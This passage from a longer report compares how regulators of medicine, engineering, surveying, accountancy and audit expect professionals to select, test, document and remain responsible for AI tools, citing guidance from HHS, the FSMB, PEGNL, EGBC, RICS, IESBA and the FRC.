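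### The federal rule on discriminatory tools

A federal civil rights rule applies to hospitals and insurers, which medical boards cannot regulate. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools" by regulation (45 CFR 92.210).

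The regulation, published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, imposes three duties on covered organisations. They must not discriminate through their use of these tools. They have an ongoing duty to make "reasonable efforts" to identify uses of tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. They must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each use they identify. The prohibition took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025.

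The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to the organisations concerned, explains what counts as reasonable. A large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer would probably have to do more than a small practice. The office may also consider whether the organisation had information about possible discrimination, used the tool as its developer intended, and had a process for evaluating its tools.

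The letter's suggestions include reading published studies and asking vendors which inputs a tool uses. If a vendor will not answer, IT staff can test whether the output changes with a patient's recorded race or sex, for example by entering the same invented patient twice and changing only that detail. Many physicians could arrange this test, even though few could trace how a model reached its output.

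One of the office's examples is an equation that estimates kidney function. An older version gave different results depending on whether the clinician selected "Black" or "non-Black", and its use led to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists. A hospital could reduce the risk by switching to a version that does not adjust for race. The rule covers even this simple equation because its definition of a decision support tool includes non-automated methods.

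The letter also discusses pulse oximeters, which can overestimate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin. This example fits the text less well, because an oximeter does not take race as an input. A hospital that looked only for inputs measuring protected characteristics could miss it, along with an AI model that disadvantages a group through something correlated with race, such as a postcode. The general prohibition might still apply to both, but the duty to search for risky tools does not cover every tool that can disadvantage a group.

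The regulation appears to still be in force. Its text was still in the federal code in July 2026. A federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but those parts dealt with gender identity. HHS did not list section 92.210 among them in its Federal Register (2026) notice, and it confirmed there that the rest of the rule remains in force.

Its practical effect on racial bias is less certain. On July 23, 2026, HHS announced that it was ending disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. This liability covers practices that harm a group without intent to discriminate. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that the changes are limited to Title VI. But the Section 1557 rule takes some of its enforcement mechanisms from Title VI, and HHS did not explain in its announcement how the change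 would affect Section 92.210.

The question matters because hospitals rarely adopt a biased tool to harm anyone. If HHS now pursued only intentional racial discrimination under Section 1557 too, it could use the general prohibition against few racially biased tools. The duties to identify and reduce risk would be easier to enforce because they depend on a tool's inputs and the organisation's efforts and require no proof of intent.

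Enforcement was already in doubt in 2025, when the American College of Radiology reported that HHS's intentions had become "less clear" after the department reorganised and removed several compliance resources from its website. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Notice of Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents*, from January 2026, does not withdraw the letter on AI. Hospitals can therefore still use the letter as a guide, although they can't be sure that anyone will check their compliance.

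### Few signs of discipline

Medical boards have so far mostly studied AI. *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (Sherman, 2026), a presentation by an FSMB lawyer giving his personal views, cites a review of public minutes from 63 boards, which found that AI had been on the agenda of 24 of them since 2023. New Mexico's board has a standing AI subcommittee, West Virginia's has created a committee, and North Dakota's has bought an AI tool to help with its own investigations. Sherman describes most boards as still at the "awareness" stage and names no physician whom a board has disciplined over the use of AI.

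Such cases may exist but go unidentified, because a board that disciplines a physician for an inaccurate note or a missed diagnosis might not record that software contributed to it. Sherman asks boards whether they would recognise an AI-related complaint. In law, fabricated citations come to light because judges and opposing lawyers look them up, but patients often do not know that a tool was involved unless the physician has followed the FSMB's advice and told them.

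### When no physician makes the decision

The FSMB's policy works best when a tool makes a suggestion and a physician decides what to do with it. Sherman thinks the existing analysis becomes harder to apply once a tool acts without a person reviewing each step. His example is UpDoc, an AI agent that adjusts patients' insulin doses between visits, within limits a clinician sets. A board could still ask that clinician why she chose those limits, but it would be harder to ask her for a rationale for each of several hundred adjustments she never saw.

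Utah has gone further by allowing a pilot in which AI renews existing prescriptions. The company Doctronic began the pilot in January 2026, with physicians reviewing the renewals in the first phase. The state's AI office authorised it under a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products under relaxed rules. Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, but the state declined. In July, 11 organisations urged the FSMB, in Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), to press state boards to oppose such systems until their legality and safety had been reviewed further.

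If the physicians' review ends, a patient harmed by a wrong renewal might have no licensed person to complain about. The FSMB anticipated this kind of problem in 2024, when it advised boards to examine how their states define the practice of medicine so that they could keep overseeing those who provide care, "human or otherwise". Whether a board can act against the software itself depends on the state's statute. Washington's medical commission is drafting a policy that only human beings can hold a licence, but that would not settle who is responsible for the software.

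The FSMB set up a workgroup on these questions on May 19, 2026 (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). The workgroup is to write a report with recommendations or model guidelines for state boards, paying particular attention to tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. The FSMB has asked it to reassess the 2024 policy, study the state sandboxes and identify good practice on consent, documentation and the standard of care for AI tools.

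Sherman's timeline includes an AI symposium in autumn 2026 and a report to the FSMB's House of Delegates in April 2027. States may act before that report is delivered. By June 2026, Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah had enacted health care AI sandboxes, seven more states had bills pending, and a national coalition was preparing others for the 2027 legislative sessions.

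## What must engineers show before relying on an AI tool?

Engineers used software to size beams and pipes long before physicians had diagnostic models, so their regulators had to decide early who is responsible for a program's mistakes. Florida's board of engineers did so in one sentence of the Florida Administrative Code's *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* (1993), which makes engineers responsible for any results they get from the software and hardware they use in their services. The sentence took effect on January 26, 1993, and had not been amended as of December 2024.

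The rule establishes who is responsible for the result, but not what a careful engineer does before using the tool. An engineer who tested a program for a month is as responsible for its output as one who downloaded it this morning.

Some American boards have added little to this for AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024), issued after many inquiries from licensees, concludes that AI is a tool like other software and that existing rules deal with it adequately. Under the opinion, licensees should review AI output, protect client data and avoid using AI on projects in which they lack established competence.

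The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors instead circulated a position statement from NCEES, the national council of engineering and surveying boards. The board's covering letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), mentions a noticeable increase in AI-generated plans and analyses and says the statement is not part of Idaho law or rule.

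In *Regulation in the AI Era*, Raybon (2025), the executive director of Florida's board, asked whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced. Raybon answered that only a licensed engineer in responsible charge, meaning one who personally directs and controls the work, can take responsibility for it. This repeats the 1993 position and leaves open the harder question of whether that engineer can truly review the algorithm's output.

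### Newfoundland and Labrador's minimum tests

The May 2026 guideline from PEGNL, the Newfoundland and Labrador regulator, is much more specific. Before relying on a tool, engineers must read its documentation, including its intended use and how its developer validated it, decide whether it suits the particular task, and take training if they need it. They must also take reasonable steps to confirm that it performs reliably on that kind of work.

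PEGNL sets a minimum for those steps. Engineers have to test the tool on problems with known answers, see how sensitive it is to changes in the inputs, look for conditions in which it fails, check for bias or uneven performance, and write down what they tested and found.

Suppose an engineer is considering a tool that proposes dimensions for retaining walls. She could run it on a dozen walls her firm has already designed and checked. She could then raise the groundwater level in one case to see whether the proposed wall gets stronger, as it should, and repeat the test for both sand and clay. A tool that does well in sand but badly in clay may suit only some of her sites. PEGNL does not specify how many cases are enough, which is partly a statistical question.

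The minimum also includes two published standards, one from Accessibility Standards Canada on accessible and equitable AI, and ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 is some evidence that an organisation is orderly, but no evidence that a program can calculate the pressure on a wall. PEGNL also doesn't make clear whether the vendor or the engineer's own firm has to comply. Requiring the firm to comply would be a lot to ask of a sole practitioner.

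### Evidence for in-house models and for language models

The evidence engineers must be able to provide depends on the type of tool. For a custom or in-house model, PEGNL expects them to show where the data came from, how they selected and checked it, how they checked the outputs, and how a qualified professional reviewed and applied the results. A firm that trained a model on its own borehole records should be able to show all of this.

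Developers of commercial assistants built on large language models rarely disclose their training data, so PEGNL asks firms that use these tools for other evidence. The engineer must show that the provider is reputable and has published its commitments on responsible AI, as well as the tool's limitations and known biases. She must also show that the tool suited the work and that she considered its limitations. If the tool retrieves documents before answering, she must record those sources and assess their quality. She must also review the output more closely to make up for what she doesn't know about the model.

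The requirement about retrieved documents is probably the most useful of these, because the engineer can act on it. She can check whether the tool's library holds a superseded edition of the building code. She can learn much less from a provider's published commitments about whether the tool's answers on drainage are right.

PEGNL's two lists cover tools developed in-house and tools built on a foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many uses), but not other ready-made products, which are common. If a specialist vendor sells a landslide-prediction tool with no language model in it, for example, the buyer has to guess which evidence to collect.

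### Can closer review replace missing data?

An engineer who used a commercial AI assistant could not comply with all the data requirements in PEGNL's guideline if she took them literally. PEGNL says engineers should ensure that any AI tool relies on data that is "complete, representative, and free from material bias", but accepts that they often cannot trace the data behind a commercial model. It later says that they "must" evaluate the representativeness of data, and makes no exception for commercial products.

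A disciplinary panel would probably resolve the conflict in her favour. PEGNL's complaints committee considers evidence "proportionate to the type of tool used", which suggests that the specific provisions on language models prevail. But PEGNL warns members of discipline for departing from its guidelines, so it should make clear which provisions prevail.

Extra human review can sometimes make up for missing information about an AI tool's training data. If an assistant proposes a steel beam, an engineer can calculate the required size from the design code, and then it makes no difference what data the model was trained on. Similarly, in PEGNL's leading example of appropriate use, AI optimises a structural design and the engineer manually checks the result against codes and practice standards.

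Suppose the assistant reads two hundred site reports and ranks the slopes by landslide risk. The engineer cannot confirm a low ranking without investigating the slope, and she is using the tool to avoid investigating all two hundred. If the model was trained on few slopes in marine clay, she needs to know that to decide which rankings to doubt, and she cannot learn it by rereading the rankings. PEGNL lists over-reliance and automation bias among the risks of AI, yet it relies most heavily on human review when the engineer knows least about the tool.

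The guideline also understates how much testing is possible. It suggests that full algorithmic verification "in the traditional sense" may be impractical for tools whose internal logic nobody can inspect, including most language models. But most of its minimum tests don't require inspecting that logic. An engineer can test a chatbot on fifty solved drainage problems without knowing how it works. The better reading is that she should both run these tests and do the closer review. PEGNL would improve the guideline by stating this outright.

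### Why software is no defence

Engineers must keep records good enough for an internal review or a complaint. PEGNL wants the records to show which tools the engineer used (including version and source), what part AI played in the work, how the engineer validated it, and which references she relied on. A lawyer's file often contains no evidence of a careless choice of software, but under this guideline an engineer's file would either document the choice or be noticeably incomplete.

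These records help to explain PEGNL's position that software cannot be a defence in discipline proceedings. The committee that screens complaints also considers the engineer's verification, oversight, openness in reporting and due diligence on the vendor, which suggests that the position does not make an engineer guilty of misconduct whenever a program makes a mistake.

A more plausible interpretation is that the engineer can answer a complaint by showing that she chose and checked the program carefully, but not by blaming the program. Imagine two engineers whose software has the same undisclosed bug and underestimates the wind load on an unusual roof. One had checked the software against hand calculations for several roofs, including an unusual one, and the other accepted the output without checking. Both are responsible for the design despite the bug, but only the first can make a good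 case that she acted competently.

PEGNL's reason is that engineering programs contain their developers' assumptions and judgments, which a user often can't discover just by running the program. The sentence ruling out the defence refers to software with engineering or geoscience principles "built in", which describes a structural analysis package better than a general-purpose chatbot. An engineer would gain little from pointing this out, because PEGNL also holds members fully responsible for their results, whatever method they used.

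The guideline is less consistent about what engineers must disclose. One provision requires proof of reliability in every professional document that involved AI, while others require disclosure only where AI materially affected the work. An engineer who used a chatbot to correct the grammar of an introduction would have to include proof of the chatbot's reliability under the first provision, but would not have to disclose its use under the others.

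### British Columbia and Ontario

British Columbia's regulator is stricter about tools that nobody can explain. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) advises engineers not to rely on AI output for projects with safety or environmental risks "unless they understand the underlying processes and reasoning" behind it. Much of engineering involves such risks, and nobody can fully trace how a large language model reaches an answer. Read literally, the advisory would rule out these models for much of the work where PEGNL allows them with closer review.

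On a less drastic reading, "reasoning" means the engineering argument for a result, which a competent engineer can reconstruct, rather than the model's internal calculations. The advisory also asks whether the engineers could have produced the same result by conventional methods and whether they can check the output before acting on it, which supports that interpretation. This reading would give engineers a workable rule, similar to the best reading of what the FSMB asks of physicians, but the advisory's wording doesn't settle the point.

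Engineers and Geoscientists BC bases its checks for AI tools on its existing guidance for design software. Under that guidance, engineers periodically run a program on a calculation whose answer they know, such as one from a textbook or a past job, or compare its result with a hand calculation. They record who did the check, when, and what they corrected. For AI, they may also need to note the tool's make and version, try a range of test cases, and record the inputs and outputs.

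The advisory distinguishes static AI, which gives identical outputs for identical inputs, from dynamic AI, which changes as it learns and may need validation at every use. Chatbots do not fit either category well. The model may stay the same between vendor updates, yet it can answer the same question differently because the software usually chooses its words partly at random. It is safer to treat a chatbot as dynamic.

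British Columbia's bylaws require a documented risk assessment for all professional work. If the assessment shows that the work is high-risk, a separate engineer must review it. Engineers have to keep records for at least ten years after a project ends. However, they may not need to record their use of an AI tool to correct grammar if an engineer reviews the result.

Professional Engineers Ontario, the provincial regulator, posted the same advisory with a covering note on November 24, 2025, under the title *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice*. The note directs Ontario engineers to their own province's statutes, regulations and code of ethics wherever the text refers to British Columbia's. The advice on testing therefore also applies in Ontario, but engineers there would have to look up the province's rules on independent review and records.

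### Alberta's calculators and Europe's three levels of risk

APEGA, Alberta's engineering regulator, says in its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) that professionals should not use AI tools in their practice if they lack the training or experience to understand the tools' risks and limitations and the validity of their results. British Columbia has a similar rule for engineers who cannot identify the risks. Both depend on the engineer's knowledge, so an engineer who can't judge a tool should not use it, even if the tool is good. APEGA does not explain how engineers can tell whether they know enough, and people who know little about language models may be the most confident that they know enough.

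APEGA also wants professionals to treat AI results "no differently than results from software, calculators, or lookup tables", by confirming that they are accurate and appropriate. Professionals are just as responsible for AI results as for the others, but the comparison is a poor guide to how much checking a result needs. Engineers check what they typed into a calculator but seldom check its multiplication, because a calculator gives the same correct answer every time. Skipping that second check would be dangerous with an AI tool that can invent a clause of a building code.

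A working group of Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering bodies, points out in its *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* that many AI systems are probabilistic and that their output can look plausible while containing errors, omissions or unsupported assumptions. Engineers should therefore treat the output as a preliminary input and approve only work they understand and can justify.

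Under the note, the checks required depend on how the tool is used. Formatting text or summarising non-critical information needs only a basic review. For technical summaries and preliminary analysis, a competent engineer should compare the output with known data, calculations or standards. Any output that influences a design decision, a safety-critical element, regulatory compliance or formal sign-off needs formal verification and validation, a clear trail to the source data, and independent review. Engineers Europe uses "verification" to mean checking that an output is correct and "validation" to mean confirming that it suits its purpose.

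This is a better starting point than the type of tool, since the same chatbot can edit a cover letter or suggest a bolt size. The type of tool mainly determines what evidence an engineer can get. PEGNL uses both to some extent, because it expects more oversight and documentation for safety-critical decisions. The European note states that AI tools need "appropriate selection" but gives no method for selecting them.

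Unlike medical boards, engineering bodies also have some influence over developers. APEGA requires licensed professionals who create AI products in their practice to validate them, and it considers complaints about that work. Engineers Canada's *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Data Science* (2026) likewise treats engineers who develop AI tools for engineering work as subject to oversight. In the United States, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants everyone who designs, deploys or oversees AI that directly affects public safety to be held to the standards of engineering licensure. This is only a position, and many people who build language models have no engineering licence.

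### An AI-written report and AI-assisted drawings

NSPE is a membership society and does not license engineers, but its Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on hypothetical cases. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* describes an experienced environmental engineer whose mentor used to review the engineer's drafts but has just retired. A client wants a report on a groundwater contaminant and design documents for changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site.

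The engineer uses AI to draft the report, then checks key facts against journal articles and searches for copied phrasing. For the drawings, the engineer uses an AI drafting tool that is new to the market, has never tried it before, and gives the results only a cursory review. The client is fairly happy with the report but remarks that it seems to have two authors. But the drawings have misaligned dimensions and omit safety features that local regulations require.

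The board found the use of AI in the report partly ethical. The engineer knew the subject and reviewed the text thoroughly, as one would review an intern's draft. However, the engineer had put the client's information into the tool without permission and had not included the necessary technical citations. The board reasoned that uploading the information to an "open-source interface" amounted to making it public. This seems confused, because disclosure depends on where the information goes, and an engineer can run open-source software on an office computer without sending data to anyone.

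Failing to stay in responsible charge of the drawings was unethical, though using AI for them was not unethical in itself. The board expects an engineer to set guidelines and constraints for the tool, challenge its recommendations and understand its output before accepting it. AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work.

NSPE defines responsible charge as active involvement "from conception to completion", and reviewing finished drawings does not count. So if a tool produced a whole layout from one prompt, even a line-by-line check might not have been enough. The board does not explain why a review after drafting was enough for the report. This may be because the engineer had monitored the site for over a year and could write up an analysis from that knowledge, whereas the drafting tool was making design decisions. An engineer who wants to use a drafting tool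 safely should probably make the main design decisions first.

The board did not separately criticise the choice of an untried tool, although it mentioned that the tool was new and unfamiliar. The courts that sanctioned lawyers for false citations took a similar approach. Testing the tool on one of the engineer's past projects might have shown that it omitted safety features, and PEGNL's guideline would have required a similar test.

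The society's older cases address the choice of tools a little more directly. In a 1998 case, an engineer bought a CD-ROM advertised with the words "never designed a highway before? No problem", and began to offer design services without experience in the field or with the software. The society's board considered this unethical. Doing the same with AI would also break the Texas board's rule against using it to take on unfamiliar work. In a 1990 case on computer-assisted design, the society's board warned that engineers might use such tools as a substitute for judgment.

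The board's discussion and conclusion differ on disclosure. In the discussion, the board reasons that AI shaped both documents enough to warrant disclosure under the society's rule on giving credit. But it concludes that there is no duty to disclose unless the contract requires it, and only encourages openness when AI plays a substantial role.

### How surveyors must justify the choice in writing

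Surveyors have more explicit duties when they select a tool. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) sets mandatory requirements in its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), which has applied to all members and regulated firms since March 9, 2026 (RICS, 2026). RICS will take the standard into account in disciplinary cases and thinks judges are likely to do the same.

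The main requirements cover AI output that has a material impact on a surveying service, such as a summary of documents that a surveyor relies on in a report. Before using a system for such output, a firm must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool for the task. It must consider the alternatives, the risks of error and bias, and the consequences if something goes wrong. A standing policy that covers each service is enough. The firm must also keep a register of its AI systems that lists each one's purpose, date of first use and next review date.

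None of the engineering documents is as explicit in requiring a firm to compare AI with other ways of doing the job. Under such a requirement, a firm that values houses would have to explain why it uses an AI model instead of, for example, a surveyor with a spreadsheet of recent sales, and it might well find that the spreadsheet is better.

RICS requires a firm to send the supplier written questions before buying a system. They must cover its environmental impact, the people involved in its development, data protection, permissions for personal data, the quality and gaps of its training data, and the supplier's liability. If the supplier doesn't answer, the firm must identify the resulting risks and record them in a risk register, which it reviews at least quarterly. RICS deals with missing information more openly than PEGNL, although a firm could comply by recording a serious gap and buying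 the product anyway.

The list covers the accuracy of the training data but, surprisingly, not how often the tool's output is wrong. The firm must consider the risk of errors from the information it has, and must record how far anyone has tested the system in practice, but Pullinger and Rowlands set no minimum test. A record that nobody had tested it would seem to satisfy that requirement. A surveyor would benefit from using PEGNL's test against known answers.

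Once the system is in use, a named surveyor must take responsibility for a written decision on the reliability of its output. The decision must list assumptions and concerns, explain whether anything could reduce each concern, and conclude whether the output is fit for its intended purpose. For automated or high-volume work, firms can instead check random samples at regular intervals. A surveyor may therefore have to write more about a chatbot's summary of one lease than about any single valuation in a batch of five thousand.

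## What do accountancy codes ask before an AI output is used?

RICS requires surveyors to record in writing whether an AI output is reliable enough to use. Accountants face the same decision under the international code of ethics, but the code gives them a list of considerations instead of a form. IESBA, which writes the code, added the list in its 2023 technology revisions. It intended the revisions to apply to any technology, including future technology as far as possible, so they cover forecasting spreadsheets as well as language models.

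The code has separate provisions for accountants in business, who work for an employer such as a manufacturer, and accountants in public practice, who serve clients through a firm. Paragraph R220.8 applies to those in business. Before using the output of technology, they must exercise professional judgment about what steps, if any, to take so that the information they prepare meets the code's requirements, including that it not mislead anyone. The duty is the same whether the employer built the tool or bought it.

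### The eight factors

The code follows R220.8 with eight factors to consider. The first two are the nature of the activity and how far the accountant will rely on the output. For example, an accountant at a building-supplies wholesaler might want to use a machine learning tool to predict which customers won't pay. A mistake wastes a phone call if the company only uses the tool to choose which customers to telephone first, but it could mislead investors if the prediction becomes the bad-debt figure in the published accounts.

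The third factor is whether she can understand, explain and use the tool and judge whether it suits the purpose, or has access to an expert who can. The fourth is whether anyone has properly tested and evaluated it for that purpose. A tool tested on credit-card holders may do badly with builders, who often pay late but in full.

The fifth factor is prior experience with the tool and whether its use for the task is generally accepted. This is probably the weakest of the eight. Other wholesalers may have bought the tool because their competitors did, and, as with lawyers' research tools, users may have found no errors only because they checked the output lightly.

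The last three are the employer's oversight of the tool's development, operation and updating; the controls on who may use it and how; and the appropriateness of its inputs. Those inputs include people's decisions as well as data. For example, if a sales manager can relabel a slow payer's invoices as "disputed" before the tool runs, the forecast may be wrong however good the model is.

Nearly all of these factors are about the tool and its setting, so an accountant who followed this list would examine the tool before it produced any output. Courts, by contrast, have mostly punished lawyers for failing to check a particular output. The accountant would still have to check the output under her general duty of due care.

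Section 320 has the matching provisions for accountants in public practice, who must determine whether using the output is appropriate for the intended purpose. The factors are almost the same, with the accountant's firm in place of the employer.

In a joint response to IESBA's draft, the accountancy bodies ACCA and CA ANZ (2022) supported the factors but warned that these could lead to subjective and inconsistent judgments. This criticism is fair because the code sets no minimum number of test cases or maximum error rate, so two careful accountants could consider all eight factors and reach opposite conclusions about the same product. The two bodies also thought IESBA should have included the risks of not using technology.

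### Can the accountant get the information?

Under the code, accountants also consider whether their position in the organisation allows them to get the information needed to assess these factors. A finance director can ask a vendor for test results and refuse to sign the contract without them, but a trainee who joins after the tool is installed has no such influence and may not know who bought it.

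This is more realistic than Oregon's policy for physicians, which expects the same AI literacy from a doctor whether or not the hospital chose the tool. But it does not excuse the trainee, because if she cannot find out whether anyone has tested the tool, she has no good basis for judging its output appropriate to use.

In preparatory work for the revisions, a working group set up by IESBA concluded that an accountant "need not be the expert who can explain the tool". She should have access to such an expert and understand enough to be comfortable with the tool's inputs, processing and outputs.

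The code will become stricter about outside experts on December 15, 2026, when, according to IESBA's overview of the 2025 edition, most of its new provisions on using their work take effect. These provisions require accountants to evaluate an expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity. If they extend to advice about software, an accountant could not simply take the word of the vendor's own engineer, whereas a lawyer arguably can under the ABA's opinion.

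### Why the code treats ignorance as a threat

Under the code's conceptual framework, accountants look for "threats", meaning circumstances that could stop them from complying with fundamental principles such as objectivity and competence. They evaluate each threat and deal with any that is too serious. The usual examples of threats are financial, such as owning shares in a client.

The 2023 revisions added examples of self-interest threats that involve technology. One is that the accountant may lack the information and expertise, or access to an expert with enough understanding, to use the tool and explain why it suits the purpose. Another is that the tool may be unsuitable.

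That label fits because the accountant usually gains from going ahead. The tool finishes a two-day job in ten minutes, and admitting that she doesn't understand it may embarrass her and slow the work. Her interest in using the output can then influence her judgment of whether it is good enough. The code also warns of automation bias, which would make her more inclined to accept the output.

The code treats an accountant's ignorance of an AI tool as a threat to her compliance with its principles, so she can act before any harm occurs. She asks whether a reasonable and informed third party would think that she could still comply. If not, she can remove the cause, perhaps by estimating bad debts from the age of each invoice instead of using the tool. Or she can apply a safeguard, such as having a specialist compare the tool's predictions for last year with what customers paid. If neither works,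 she must decline or stop the activity.

An instruction to decline can be hard to follow. A partner can refuse an engagement, but a junior employee who refuses to use the company's approved forecasting system may risk her job.

### How the code becomes binding

These provisions bind an accountant only once a national code or a professional body has adopted them. In Australia, the Accounting Professional & Ethical Standards Board added the technology revisions to the national code, APES 110, effective January 1, 2025. Members of the country's main accountancy bodies must follow that code, and those bodies can discipline members who breach it.

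South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, issued that country's version directly in its *Final Pronouncement* (2023), but it covers only registered auditors. In the UK, the revisions to the code of ICAS, the Scottish chartered accountants' institute, took effect on the same day as in Australia, according to its *IESBA issues snapshot on the ethical implications of using technology, including AI*.

### The 2026 staff publication

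IESBA's staff have since written guidance, *Emerging Technologies* (2026), on the kinds of technology that make the eight factors hard to apply. It covers AI, blockchain-type ledgers, quantum computing and software that automates routine office tasks. The guidance does not alter the code, and it is organised around characteristics that technologies share so that it will remain useful as products change.

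*Seven ways technology can challenge ethics*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes several of these characteristics. Opacity can hide errors, biases and assumptions. Non-deterministic systems can produce different outputs from the same input. Some systems adapt continually, and all depend on the quality of their data.

These characteristics are more useful to a buyer than a general warning about AI because each one suggests a question. If a tool is non-deterministic, the wholesaler's accountant should run the same customer list through it several times before she trusts any figure. If it keeps adapting, a successful test in January may be little evidence of how well it will predict in June. Buttery (2026) explains in *IESBA issues guidance on the ethical implications of emerging technologies* that such characteristics require a deeper understanding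 from accountants. IESBA (2026) announced on July 15 that its next technology publication would address AI specifically.

### What an audit firm must do before its auditors start

An auditor rarely has to evaluate a tool alone, because a separate standard, International Standard on Quality Management 1 (ISQM 1), makes the firm responsible for its technology. ISQM 1 requires every firm that performs audits to run a system for managing audit quality. Under paragraph 32(f), the firm must aim to obtain or develop, implement, maintain and use appropriate technological resources. This applies to the firm's own tools and to those from its global network or outside vendors.

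The firm therefore does most of the selecting and monitoring of tools. Individual auditors decide whether an approved tool suits a particular client's audit, make sure that the data they enter is complete and accurate, and follow up on the results. Under a companion auditing standard, ISA 220, the partner leading the engagement must also determine that the team has sufficient and appropriate resources.

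This largely solves the trainee's problem, provided that the firm vets the tool properly. A firm has the money to test a tool and the bargaining power to question its vendor. But the individual then relies on an approval she did not give and may never have seen.

ISQM 1 was not written with language models in mind. In December 2025, the IAASB, the international board that sets the standard, decided to produce non-authoritative guidance on applying it to AI and other emerging technologies (IAASB, 2026). The board chose guidance because it is quicker to produce and easier to adapt, though firms will not have to follow it.

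### How Britain's largest firms approve their tools

The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, examined how firms carry out this duty. It covers the "certification" of tools for risk assessment and audit evidence at the six largest firms: BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. Certification includes planning, testing, approval and later monitoring. The FRC read the firms' policies and templates, met each firm and looked at a small sample of tools.

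All six firms tested whether a tool worked as intended before deploying it, for example by comparing its output with the expected result or reviewing its code. Some had no formal written policy for this. Most put every centrally approved tool through the same process regardless of risk. Some let a tool skip central approval if only a few audit teams used it, but those teams then had to assess it themselves. Some older tools had never gone through formal certification.

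Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in the certification template. The others said they passed this information on through training and guidance. That may work for a popular tool, but firms typically gave formal training only for global tools they expected to use in many audits.

Monitoring was the weakest part. Firms mainly counted how many teams used their most common tools, typically to manage licences. None formally measured whether a tool improved audit quality, for example by helping teams find misstatements.

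Firms generally recertified a tool only after it had changed, and they relied on its internal "owner" to notice the change. Two firms made owners confirm every year that nothing significant had changed, and one recertified every tool at least every three years. Waiting for a change is reasonable for software the firm controls but riskier for a commercial language model, which the vendor may alter without telling the owner.

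The firms acknowledged that their existing processes might not deal with the particular risks of AI, such as unsuitable training data or outputs that nobody can explain. They were planning changes, and the FRC urged them to make these as soon as possible because auditors were already using such tools. The firms supplied their information in the second quarter of 2024, so their processes may well have improved since. The FRC stressed that the good practices it described were not requirements.

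### A worked example with suspicious journals

On the same day, the FRC published guidance on how firms should document AI tools. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) gives an invented example about journals, the individual entries in a company's accounting records. Auditors check them for signs of fraud, traditionally with fixed rules such as flagging entries posted at midnight. The firm in the example combines those rules with a model that flags entries unlike the rest.

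The model flags a group of journals because their values are unusual for entries with that description at that time of day. The auditors investigate and find that the values are correct. They reason that the similar journals the model treated as normal may then be the suspicious ones, so they check those too. They find that the transactions were genuine but someone had given those journals the wrong description.

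The auditors could do this only because the tool showed which features had made an entry look unusual. The FRC accepts explanations that are approximate, or that describe how inputs affect outputs without revealing the model's inner workings. This standard is more workable than the FSMB's undefined "reasonable interpretation" because the explanation has a clear purpose, which is to help the auditor decide what to check next.

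The firm can keep most of its records about a widely used tool centrally, including how it chose, tested and approved the model. The audit file needs a shorter account of what the tool did, which version the team used, what they put into it and why the tool suited the audit. If a team uses a language model for research and checks every output against the cited source, the FRC accepts that less documentation of the tool may be appropriate.

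A firm that uses a vendor's tool may not be able to learn how the developer built it. The FRC allows the firm to rely on an independent assurance opinion that the tool works as intended. If the vendor updates the tool continuously without version numbers, the firm must document how it ensures the tool remains appropriate. Vendor products matter most outside the six large firms, which mostly preferred to build their own tools or get them from their networks.

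### When the output is right and the audit is still wrong

In March 2026 the FRC extended this work to generative and agentic AI. In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC described the result as the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is for the central teams that develop a firm's tools and methods, and distinguishes three risks to audit quality.

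The output may be deficient because it contains invented or distorted information, leaves something out, contradicts itself or rests on bad reasoning. People may also misunderstand a good output and misuse it. Finally, the firm's methodology may let auditors use the tool in a way that auditing standards do not allow. For example, a tool might accurately summarise what a company's managers said about its revenue, and the summary might count as sufficient evidence under the firm's manual. Auditors who followed the manual would then rely on the managers' statements without anyone having tested them.

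More verification would not solve that problem, just as it would not help the lawyer whose database lacked an appeal court. It also does not always help when the task is badly chosen. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to assess a company's controls one by one and then combine the results. The tool does so, but nobody has asked it to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so the overall assessment may be too favourable.

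Agentic systems add the risk that small errors grow as one component passes its work to the next. The system may also drift from its goal as it compresses the original instructions to save space. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) groups the remedies into system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review. How much of each a firm needs is a matter of professional judgment.

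Firms and "Responsible Individuals", the people authorised to sign audit reports, remain accountable for audit quality when they use AI, according to an FRC statement in PQ Magazine's *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI*.

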